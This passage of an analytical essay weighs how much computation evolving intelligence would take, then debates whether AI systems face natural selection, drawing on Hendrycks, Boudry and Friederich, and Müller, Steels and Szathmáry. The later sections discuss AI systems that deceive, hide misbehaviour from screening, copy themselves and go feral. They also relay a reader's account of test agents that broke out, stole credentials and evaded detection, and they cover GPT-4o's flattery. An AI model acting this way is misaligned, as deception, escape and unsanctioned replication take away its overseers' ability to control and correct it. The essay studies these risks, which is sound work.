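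Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, these savings could cut the computation by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten. Cutting Cotra's total by 5 would leave a computation that needs more than a thousand years of the world's energy at the H100's efficiency. Cutting it by 10 would leave 10³¹ operations, a huge but not absurd project that would take about 1 per cent of one year's supply. Cutting it by 25 would let a laptop finish in an afternoon. So we can't tell from this estimate whether the evolutionary route is feasible, though Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the savings would be large enough.

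The success of ordinary machine learning doesn't settle how much computation the evolutionary route would need either. The commenter who made the calculation about graphics chips also argued that a forecast based on evolution's total was worthless, because it had failed to predict what neural networks would do with far less. The reply was that Cotra had used the total only as an upper limit. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with seeing that progress would come from more computation, and examines why the forecast as a whole still turned out too slow. (By 2022 she had already moved her own middle estimate from 2050 to 2040.) But the systems that overtook the forecast learned from what people had written. They show that people can build capable machines with less computation than evolution used, but not that evolving such machines from nothing would take little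 computation.

### Could we have been lucky?

All these totals are for a single run of evolution, which may not be enough. If intelligence evolves on only one in a billion planets with life, simulating one planet's history will almost certainly not produce it.

Evolution succeeded on Earth, the only planet we have examined closely, but such success could still be rare, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet where no observers evolved. This is an observation selection effect, meaning that the conditions for making an observation restrict what we can observe. The physicist Brandon Carter (1983) argued that scientists must allow for their own limitations as living organisms, just as they routinely allow for the limitations of their instruments.

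How much we can learn from our own existence then depends on a disputed question about probability. A thought experiment has two possible universes, each with 1,000 planets that bear life. Intelligence evolves on all of them in the first universe and on only one in the second. Every planet with intelligent life has the same number of inhabitants. Before taking your own existence into account, you think the two universes are equally likely.

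Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all observers. In both universes, every observer finds that evolution produced intelligence on her planet, although in the second they all live on one planet. You were certain to observe this in either universe, so observing it leaves the odds even.

The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is itself a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. The first universe has 1,000 times as many, so the odds in its favour are 1,000 to 1. (Someone who forgot about the selection effect and treated the Earth as a planet picked at random would arrive at the same odds.)

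Self-indication is therefore the convenient rule for Chalmers, but it is hard to accept without reservation. Shulman and Bostrom consider a version in which intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Someone who follows self-indication should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that this is false, even if all the other evidence made it a trillion trillion times more likely than the alternative. She should also be certain that infinitely many observers like her exist if she gives that any chance at all. Many people would sooner doubt the rule than accept such conclusions by reasoning alone. The self-sampling assumption also has a problem, because its answers can depend on which class of observers you imagine yourself picked from.

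### Clever animals on other branches

Under the self-sampling assumption, our own intelligence is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because all observers must find that their own ancestors evolved it. The intelligence of other animals might be evidence, since observers need not find intelligent animals on distant branches of the tree of life.

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Our common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated from our line about 100 million years ago, also use tools. Biologists call this separate evolution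 of similar abilities convergent evolution.

Suppose you are undecided about whether octopus-like cleverness evolves separately on every planet with observers or on only 1 per cent of them. Finding octopuses on Earth favours the first hypothesis by 100 to 1. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that it was probably not extraordinarily hard for animals like these to evolve from ones with early nervous systems.

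They acknowledge that nervous systems in all these animals may go back to a single origin, which could have been a fluke. The shared ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made later brains possible, much as eyes in very different animals use the same family of light-sensitive proteins. In his slides on the subject, Shulman adds that the hard step may lie between the intelligence of a chimpanzee or an octopus and our own. An octopus's brain may work in a way that can't be scaled up, just as a chess program can't be extended to run a business. Crows and elephants are also less independent as examples than they look, because modern birds and mammals both prospered after an asteroid wiped out most of the dinosaurs.

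*We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (Miles, 2024) treats human intelligence as a one-in-a-billion event because only one species in more than a billion has reached it. That ratio doesn't measure the odds, because most of those species were never on the way to large brains, and once one species had taken over the planet, it left little room for a second. People have already driven many species to extinction, and our closest relatives, the other hominids, are gone.

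### The timing of the steps

The timing of our evolution is also evidence of how much luck intelligence needed. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will stay habitable for roughly another billion years. Watson (2008) estimates about the same remaining time for large, complex organisms. Carter thought it would be a strange coincidence if intelligence typically took about as long to evolve as planets stay habitable, so he expected it to take either far less time or far longer. If it took far less, we should expect to have appeared early, but we appeared late. He concluded that intelligence probably takes far longer and never appears on most planets like ours.

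However, the same reasoning limits how many improbable steps there can have been. The economist Robin Hanson illustrates this with burglars who each have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only from burglars who succeed. In a typical success, the two easy locks took almost no time and the three hard ones took about a quarter of an hour each, although the hardest takes 100 times as long on average as the easiest of the three. The time left over is also about a quarter of an hour.

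If several very unlikely steps all happened within a fixed period, their dates are scattered over it at random. If the habitable period is 5.5 billion years and 4.4 billion had passed when we arrived, the chance that all *n* steps fell in that first four-fifths is 0.8ⁿ. That is 51 per cent for three steps, 21 per cent for seven (Hanson calculates the same figure), and about 1 per cent for twenty. Because a fifth of the period was still left, there can't have been hundreds of improbable steps, and there were probably no more than about seven.

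Improbable steps should also be far apart in time. If one of seven happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, the chance that another did too is under 1 per cent. The change from apes to humans could still be a hard step despite its speed, because animals may have had everything else in place for 100 million years before the one lucky change happened. The person who began the 2022 discussion therefore went too far in suggesting that the change was too quick to count as one.

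This method limits the number of hard steps, but not their difficulty. The successful burglar's report would look the same whether a lock took ten hours to pick on average or a million years. Shulman and Bostrom also admit that the method can't detect dead ends. Perhaps some kind of nervous system evolves quickly on every planet, but only a rare kind can develop into a human brain, and whichever comes first keeps the others out. Most planets would then never evolve human-level intelligence, but the timing of evolution on the lucky ones would look ordinary.

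Other scientists dispute the idea of hard steps. Ball (2025), in *We Might Not Be So Strange*, reports research suggesting that the steps may not have been so improbable, and emphasises environmental conditions. For example, animals may have had to wait for oxygen to build up in the air, a delay that an engineer would not face. If so, we arrived late because the planet's chemistry was slow, and our late arrival is weak evidence of how much luck evolution needed.

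Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects do not severely weaken the evolutionary argument. The self-indication assumption supports it strongly, and the self-sampling assumption gives it mixed and perhaps moderate support. This is a fair reading of the evidence up to the level of crows and octopuses. For the step from there to human intelligence, self-sampling leaves the question almost as open as before.

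### Paying for luck

More computation can also make up for a low chance of success. If one planet in 10²⁰ produces intelligence, an engineer could simulate 10²⁰ planets. A commenter in the 2022 discussion pointed out that one long run is much more likely to succeed than many short ones using the same total computation. If there are *n* hard steps, the chance of completing them all rises with the *n*th power of the time available. With ten hard steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000.

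To make up for odds of 1 in 10²⁰, the run must therefore be about 10²⁰ᐟⁿ times as long, where n is the number of hard steps. With ten hard steps that is 100 times, which would raise Cotra's total from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴³. With two it is 10 billion times, and with one it is 10²⁰ times. The extra computation is smallest when the odds are spread over many steps, but the timing evidence suggests that there were few.

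The figure of 10²⁰ comes from a model Hanson built to explain why humanity appeared so early in the history of the universe, and in an infinite universe the true odds could be far worse. But an engineer needs extra computation to make up for luck only in the steps she repeats. If the improbable event was the origin of life or of complex cells, it adds nothing to the computation she needs, because she starts with working programs. If it was the step from an ape's mind to ours, she needs enough computation to overcome its full improbability, unless she can find a way to avoid repeating it.

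## Whether AI systems are already under natural selection

These costs apply to deliberately evolving an intelligent program. Natural selection can start without anyone intending it, and some researchers think it already acts on the AI systems that companies build and sell.

Web browsers show what selection among products looks like. People wrote all the code, but nobody planned the sequence of changes. In the 1990s people read simple pages with browsers such as Mosaic and Netscape. Developers added tabs, video and pop-up blockers, and users took up the browsers they liked and dropped the rest. Internet Explorer had a head start because it came with Windows, but it lost its users anyway, and Microsoft's replacement runs on the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

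### The case for selfish machines

The browsers are an example from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, in which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection. The systems vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. New systems resemble earlier ones, even when developers train them from scratch, because developers reuse designs, data and training methods. Some systems also spread more than others.

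Hendrycks then argues that selection tends to favour selfish traits. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads the system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not this is intentional. For example, a male lion that kills a rival's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon die out.

Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a competitor tells its agent not to get caught. The two agents usually behave the same way, but in the rare cases where an undetected offence is profitable, the second does better, and other companies copy it. Over many generations, Hendrycks expects this to favour agents that deceive people and gain power. One careful developer cannot prevent this, because less careful developers will build agents that outcompete hers. Animals evolve to help relatives and others that can return favours,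 but people may have little to offer AI systems that do everything better than we do.

This definition of selfishness is broad. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that are harder to interpret. Hendrycks adds that an AI that puts someone out of work is often behaving selfishly too. By that standard, a combine harvester is also selfish, because it spread at the expense of farmhands. Such a broad definition makes it easier to show that selfish systems will spread, but it also makes their spread weaker evidence of danger.

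Hendrycks supports the step from biology to AI with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. It describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in the average = cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + mean(*w* × Δ*z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is a member's score on the trait, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, *w̄* is the average number of copies, and Δ*z* is the difference between a copy and its original. The covariance, cov(*w*, *z*), is positive when members with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The rest of the formula covers changes that happen during copying.

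Suppose 50 of 100 agents cut legal corners (*z* = 1) and the other 50 do not (*z* = 0). The corner-cutters leave 1.2 copies each on average and the others 0.8. The covariance between *z* and the number of copies is 0.1, so the share of corner-cutters rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If developers then retrain the copies and a quarter of the corner-cutting ones stop cutting corners, that contributes −0.15, and the share falls to 45 per cent instead.

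The equation applies to AI, as Hendrycks says, but it doesn't specify who or what determines its values. If developers refuse to copy agents that cut corners, the covariance between cutting corners and being copied is negative, and the equation predicts that such agents will disappear.

### A bacterium, a dog breed and a language model

Populations that meet the minimal conditions for selection can still differ greatly. In 2009 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed comparing them in "Darwinian spaces", where each dimension stands for one feature of a population, such as how faithfully its members copy themselves.

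Populations also differ in the smoothness of their fitness landscape, meaning how gradually reproductive success changes when a trait changes slightly. They differ too in how much success depends on their members' own features. If lightning kills one squirrel and misses another, the difference in how many descendants they leave is due to luck. Godfrey-Smith calls a population a paradigm case when it has the properties that let selection build complex adaptations, and a marginal case when it lacks several of them.

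*The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, applies this scheme to AI and gives most weight to a further dimension, how much intelligent agents direct the process. Three populations compare roughly as follows on the dimensions that matter here.

| | Bacterium | Dog breed | Commercial language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random copying errors | Random mutations and the mixing of two parents' genes | Mostly deliberate changes by engineers |
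| Size of a typical change | Tiny | Small | Often large, including a complete replacement |
| Inheritance | From the parent cell, with some genes from unrelated bacteria | From two parents | From earlier models, including competitors' |
| What success depends on | Mostly the cell's own traits | Traits that breeders notice and like | The model's abilities, its price and its owner's reach |
| Who controls reproduction | Nobody | The breeder | The company |

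The bacterium is not a paradigm case in every respect, since bacteria often pick up genes from other lineages. But nobody guides its mutations or chooses which cells divide. A dog's mutations are as random as a wolf's, and the two differ in the last two rows of the table.

Language models are furthest from the paradigm case of natural selection. A computer can copy a model's file without error, so variation has to come from another source. Engineers can also take ideas from any lineage. Researchers at Google published the transformer design in 2017, and most leading language models have used it since, including those made by other companies. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection has less effect when lines of descent mix in this way. A model's spread may also depend on something other than its own qualities. If a phone maker installs a model on a hundred million phones, it will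 have many users even if it is mediocre, as Internet Explorer did.

### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but they argue that Hendrycks uses the term in two senses. In their view, he shows that selection in the broad sense, which includes breeding, applies to AI, and then predicts the results of blind selection, the kind that led lions to kill cubs. Hendrycks says in an appendix that he ignores the difference because it has little theoretical importance in biology. They reply that it is crucial to which traits will spread.

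Dogs are their main evidence. Breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people, or refused to breed from them, and this has produced many breeds that show little aggression and readily obey. Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction, and feral when it has escaped that control. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw.

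Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. The argument shows only that selfishness is not the default outcome when people do the selecting. Whether it emerges depends on what those people want and notice.

A system that understood how people were selecting it might behave well only while they watched. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system with a reason to hide its motives must already be selfish, so the objection assumes the selfishness it should explain. They are right that selection would not have produced that selfishness. But a system's goals might give it a reason to protect itself and so to hide its intentions, and the objection then requires only that selection fail to remove it.

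Suppose that ten of 100 candidate models misbehave openly and one misbehaves only in secret. Screening removes the ten and leaves 90, so the share of secret offenders rises from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent. Screening fails to remove the trait but hardly spreads it. The trait would spread further only if secret misbehaviour also made a model more successful, as in Hendrycks's example of the agent that avoids getting caught.

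### Whether a market can breed for safety

Companies choose what to sell under pressure from rivals, and the combined result may be one that none of them intended. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and regulators set standards for all of them. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Boudry and Friederich make a similar case for nuclear power, which they say causes very few deaths for the energy it produces.

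The airline comparison fits AI faults that customers can see and trace to a company, as passengers can with a crash. It fits less well where the fault is rare or customers like it.

Customers sometimes like a model's faults, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In April 2025 the company released an update trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. In August the company replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, but users who had grown attached to it protested, and OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. Hendrycks had listed merely appearing useful among the traits that could help an AI spread, and GPT-4o's pleasing manner helped it last. The model did nothing to save itself. OpenAI made every decision, including the decision to withdraw the update, as people are supposed to do in domestication.

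People are also selecting systems whose workings they do not understand. Boudry and Friederich point out that breeders did the same for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes, sometimes with bad results, as when a new variety of potato turned out to be poisonous. This ignorance makes breeding riskier, but it does not make the selection blind in the sense that favours selfishness.

### Evolvable AI

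The virus evolution researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry take a darker view in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. The abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

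They expect such evolution to be fast. Animals cannot pass on learned skills through their genes, but AI systems could pass on what they learn. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the paper, AI systems could also improve by design, without waiting for a lucky mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares them with bacteria, which can become resistant to an antibiotic by taking in genes from other lineages. A language model might likewise work out what it needed in order to replicate, and then find code that did it. Boudry and Friederich think such borrowing makes evolution less Darwinian, but the bacteria show that it can also make evolution faster and harder to stop.

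Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think evolvable AI could become dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence. Viruses have no brains, yet people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox, in centuries of trying. Software can also spread without being intelligent. In 2003 a worm called Slammer, only 376 bytes long, infected at least 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. *Robot Evolution* similarly argued in 2021 that physical robots that evolve could do serious harm with only animal-level intelligence, and that, like ants or wasps, they might achieve together what none could alone.

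Boudry replied in May 2026. In the Quillette version, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, he welcomes the attention to evolution, which he thinks most writers on AI risk neglect. He equates the breeder and ecosystem scenarios with domestication and ferality, and says that today's systems are further from ferality than the paper suggests. In his own version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he again stresses that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

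In a discussion with readers, Boudry offered computer viruses as a natural experiment. They have circulated on billions of machines since the 1980s without taking over the internet. But *The Selfish Machine* lists most computer viruses as a marginal case of evolution because they have no source of variation. Some viruses change their disguise each time they spread, which helps them get past scanners but gives them no new abilities. Their history therefore shows that defenders can usually contain software that copies itself, but it is much weaker evidence about software that also evolves.

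One reader noted that feral dogs still behave much like pets because their ancestors' breeding stays in their genes, and Boudry agreed. An AI bred to be docile might also stay docile for a while after escaping, though it is unclear for how long. Dingoes descend from dogs that people brought to Australia more than 3,000 years ago, and they now hunt kangaroos. That change took many hundreds of dog generations, but a program might go through as many in a week.

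### The exchange in the journal

Boudry also sent the journal a short commentary. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that even breeding can go wrong, because people can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a model fails disastrously in one conversation in a million. A company that tests it in 10,000 conversations has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no such failure. If customers have ten million conversations with it a day, it will fail disastrously about ten times a day.

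This is a good argument for breeding AI more cautiously, but it isn't evidence that AI is no longer bred. In his July reply, Boudry concedes that the risk is real and repeats that breeders have always selected on outward traits.

The two sides disagree more sharply about deception. Müller and colleagues say that AI systems already deceive people and could use this to gain leverage over them. Boudry says this only looks like deception, because a model's future spread does not depend on whether it succeeds. He contrasts this with a moth whose wings mimic something else, which does not intend to deceive anyone either, but whose genes spread if the mimicry works. His contrast holds within a single conversation, where a successful lie does not lead to more copies of the model. But it is too sharp overall, because developers keep and copy models partly for the impression they make on users, as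 the case of GPT-4o shows.

They also dispute how much caution is reasonable. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and would plan for the worst outcome that experts take seriously. Boudry objects that the principle leaves out the harm of going without a technology, and gives the suspension of a Covid vaccine as an example. They agree on the most relevant measure. Boudry supports a ban on releasing AI agents that replicate themselves, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want people to keep complete control of AI reproduction.

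### How an AI system could go feral

AI systems would evolve as feral animals do only if they copied themselves without permission, the copies differed in ways that their own copies inherited, and the copies obtained their own resources.

Müller and colleagues cite preprints in which AI systems copied themselves without human instruction or authorisation. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that leading models were getting better at the skills needed to copy themselves, but were unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions. Copying alone is also not enough for natural selection, which requires differences between the copies.

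Changing a model is expensive, but variation can also come from an agent's instructions, stored memories and tools, which it can rewrite cheaply and pass to a copy. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest that regulators check for this directly by examining five properties: whether a system can copy itself, whether changes persist in the copies, what produces the changes, what selects among them, and what access the system has to its surroundings, for example through web browsers, cloud computing or robots. They also propose that developers keep records of descent for instructions, memories and the like, and that agents be forbidden to acquire computing resources on their own.

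Whether AI systems are under natural selection depends on who controls the resources used to copy them. Imagine agents that sell translations online and spend everything they earn on running copies of themselves, at £100 a month for each copy. One variant earns £90 a month for each copy and another earns £110. After two years the first has shrunk to 8 per cent of its original numbers and the second has grown almost tenfold, although nobody scored them and neither variant needed a wish to survive. If a company received the earnings and paid for the computing, it would choose which agents to copy, as a farmer chooses which livestock to breed.

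Some people think AI systems cannot be under natural selection because they depend on humans. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* holds that computers cannot succeed humans by evolution unless they learn to replicate entirely without human help and keep getting better at it. In *Darwin’s LLMs*, bturtel thinks today's language models already vary, inherit and undergo selection, and that they can evolve even though they need human developers and hardware. Depending on humans does not mean being controlled by them. A flu virus, for example, needs human cells for every copy it makes, but we do not decide which strains our cells copy.

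A reader of Boudry's July post argued that the line had already disappeared. That month, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had broken out and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which the reader saw as a kind of self-preservation and replication. In the reader's account, the agents stole credentials, moved their control channel between public services over a weekend, and kept starting short-lived computing environments to avoid detection. The attack shows that containment can fail badly, but the account does not describe the start of a lineage, because it does not mention successful agents leaving altered descendants that survived on the resources those agents had gained.

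### What remains of the objection about drive and environment

Unplanned selection doesn't require anyone to give machines a drive to survive or to model the pressures that made our ancestors intelligent, two things Landgrebe and Smith argued nobody knows how to do. The translation agents that earn too little stop running, and their environment consists of real customers and competitors, so nobody has to simulate one.

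The objection describes current AI systems fairly well, but it does not show that machine evolution is impossible. No AI system is known to sustain itself, and Boudry agrees with Landgrebe and Smith that today's systems have no drive to survive. This is because companies own the chips, decide what runs on them and try to remove systems that misbehave. Those arrangements could change through carelessness or on purpose, and no theorem about complex systems rules that out.

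Landgrebe and Smith have a better reply, which is that a program can be very good at spreading and still not be intelligent.

### Persistence is not superintelligence

Blind selection favours whatever leaves the most copies. It made Spiegelman's RNA and the parasites in Tierra simpler. Feral AI would face a similar pressure, because copies that pay for their own computing would pay more to run a bigger model. A model with 670 billion parameters, at one byte each, would not fit in the memory of eight Nvidia H100 chips. A much smaller model that earned nearly as much on a single chip would leave more descendants.

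Intelligence would spread where it gained more resources than it used. Competition with security experts might favor it, much as parasites in Avida drove their hosts to become more complex. Yet Boudry observes that arms races rarely end in permanent victory, and that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts. This is only slightly reassuring. After Australians released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control rabbits, milder strains took over within a few years because rabbits that lived longer infected more others, but the strains that became common still killed most of the rabbits they infected.

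Feral systems would also struggle to build better models. Training one on the scale of Grok 4 would occupy 16,000 H100 chips for a year. Copies could keep improving their instructions and tools, but the experiments with self-rewriting coding agents suggest that the underlying model limits how much such changes can help.

Companies have the chips, and they select for ability because customers pay for it. The strongest pressure towards superintelligence therefore comes from breeding, where engineers choose the changes and decide what to keep. Superintelligence produced that way would not have evolved spontaneously, however many rounds of selection took place, because people would have been trying to make it intelligent from the start.

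A highly capable system could still escape after people had bred it, and selection for persistence would then act on intelligence that human breeding had produced. Boudry and Friederich doubt that such a system would leave its future to chance, since it could design its own successors. That may be true of a single system. If several escaped and competed for the same chips, though, each could plan its own successors but not the others'. Selection could still act among them, just as competition puts many companies out of business even though they plan.
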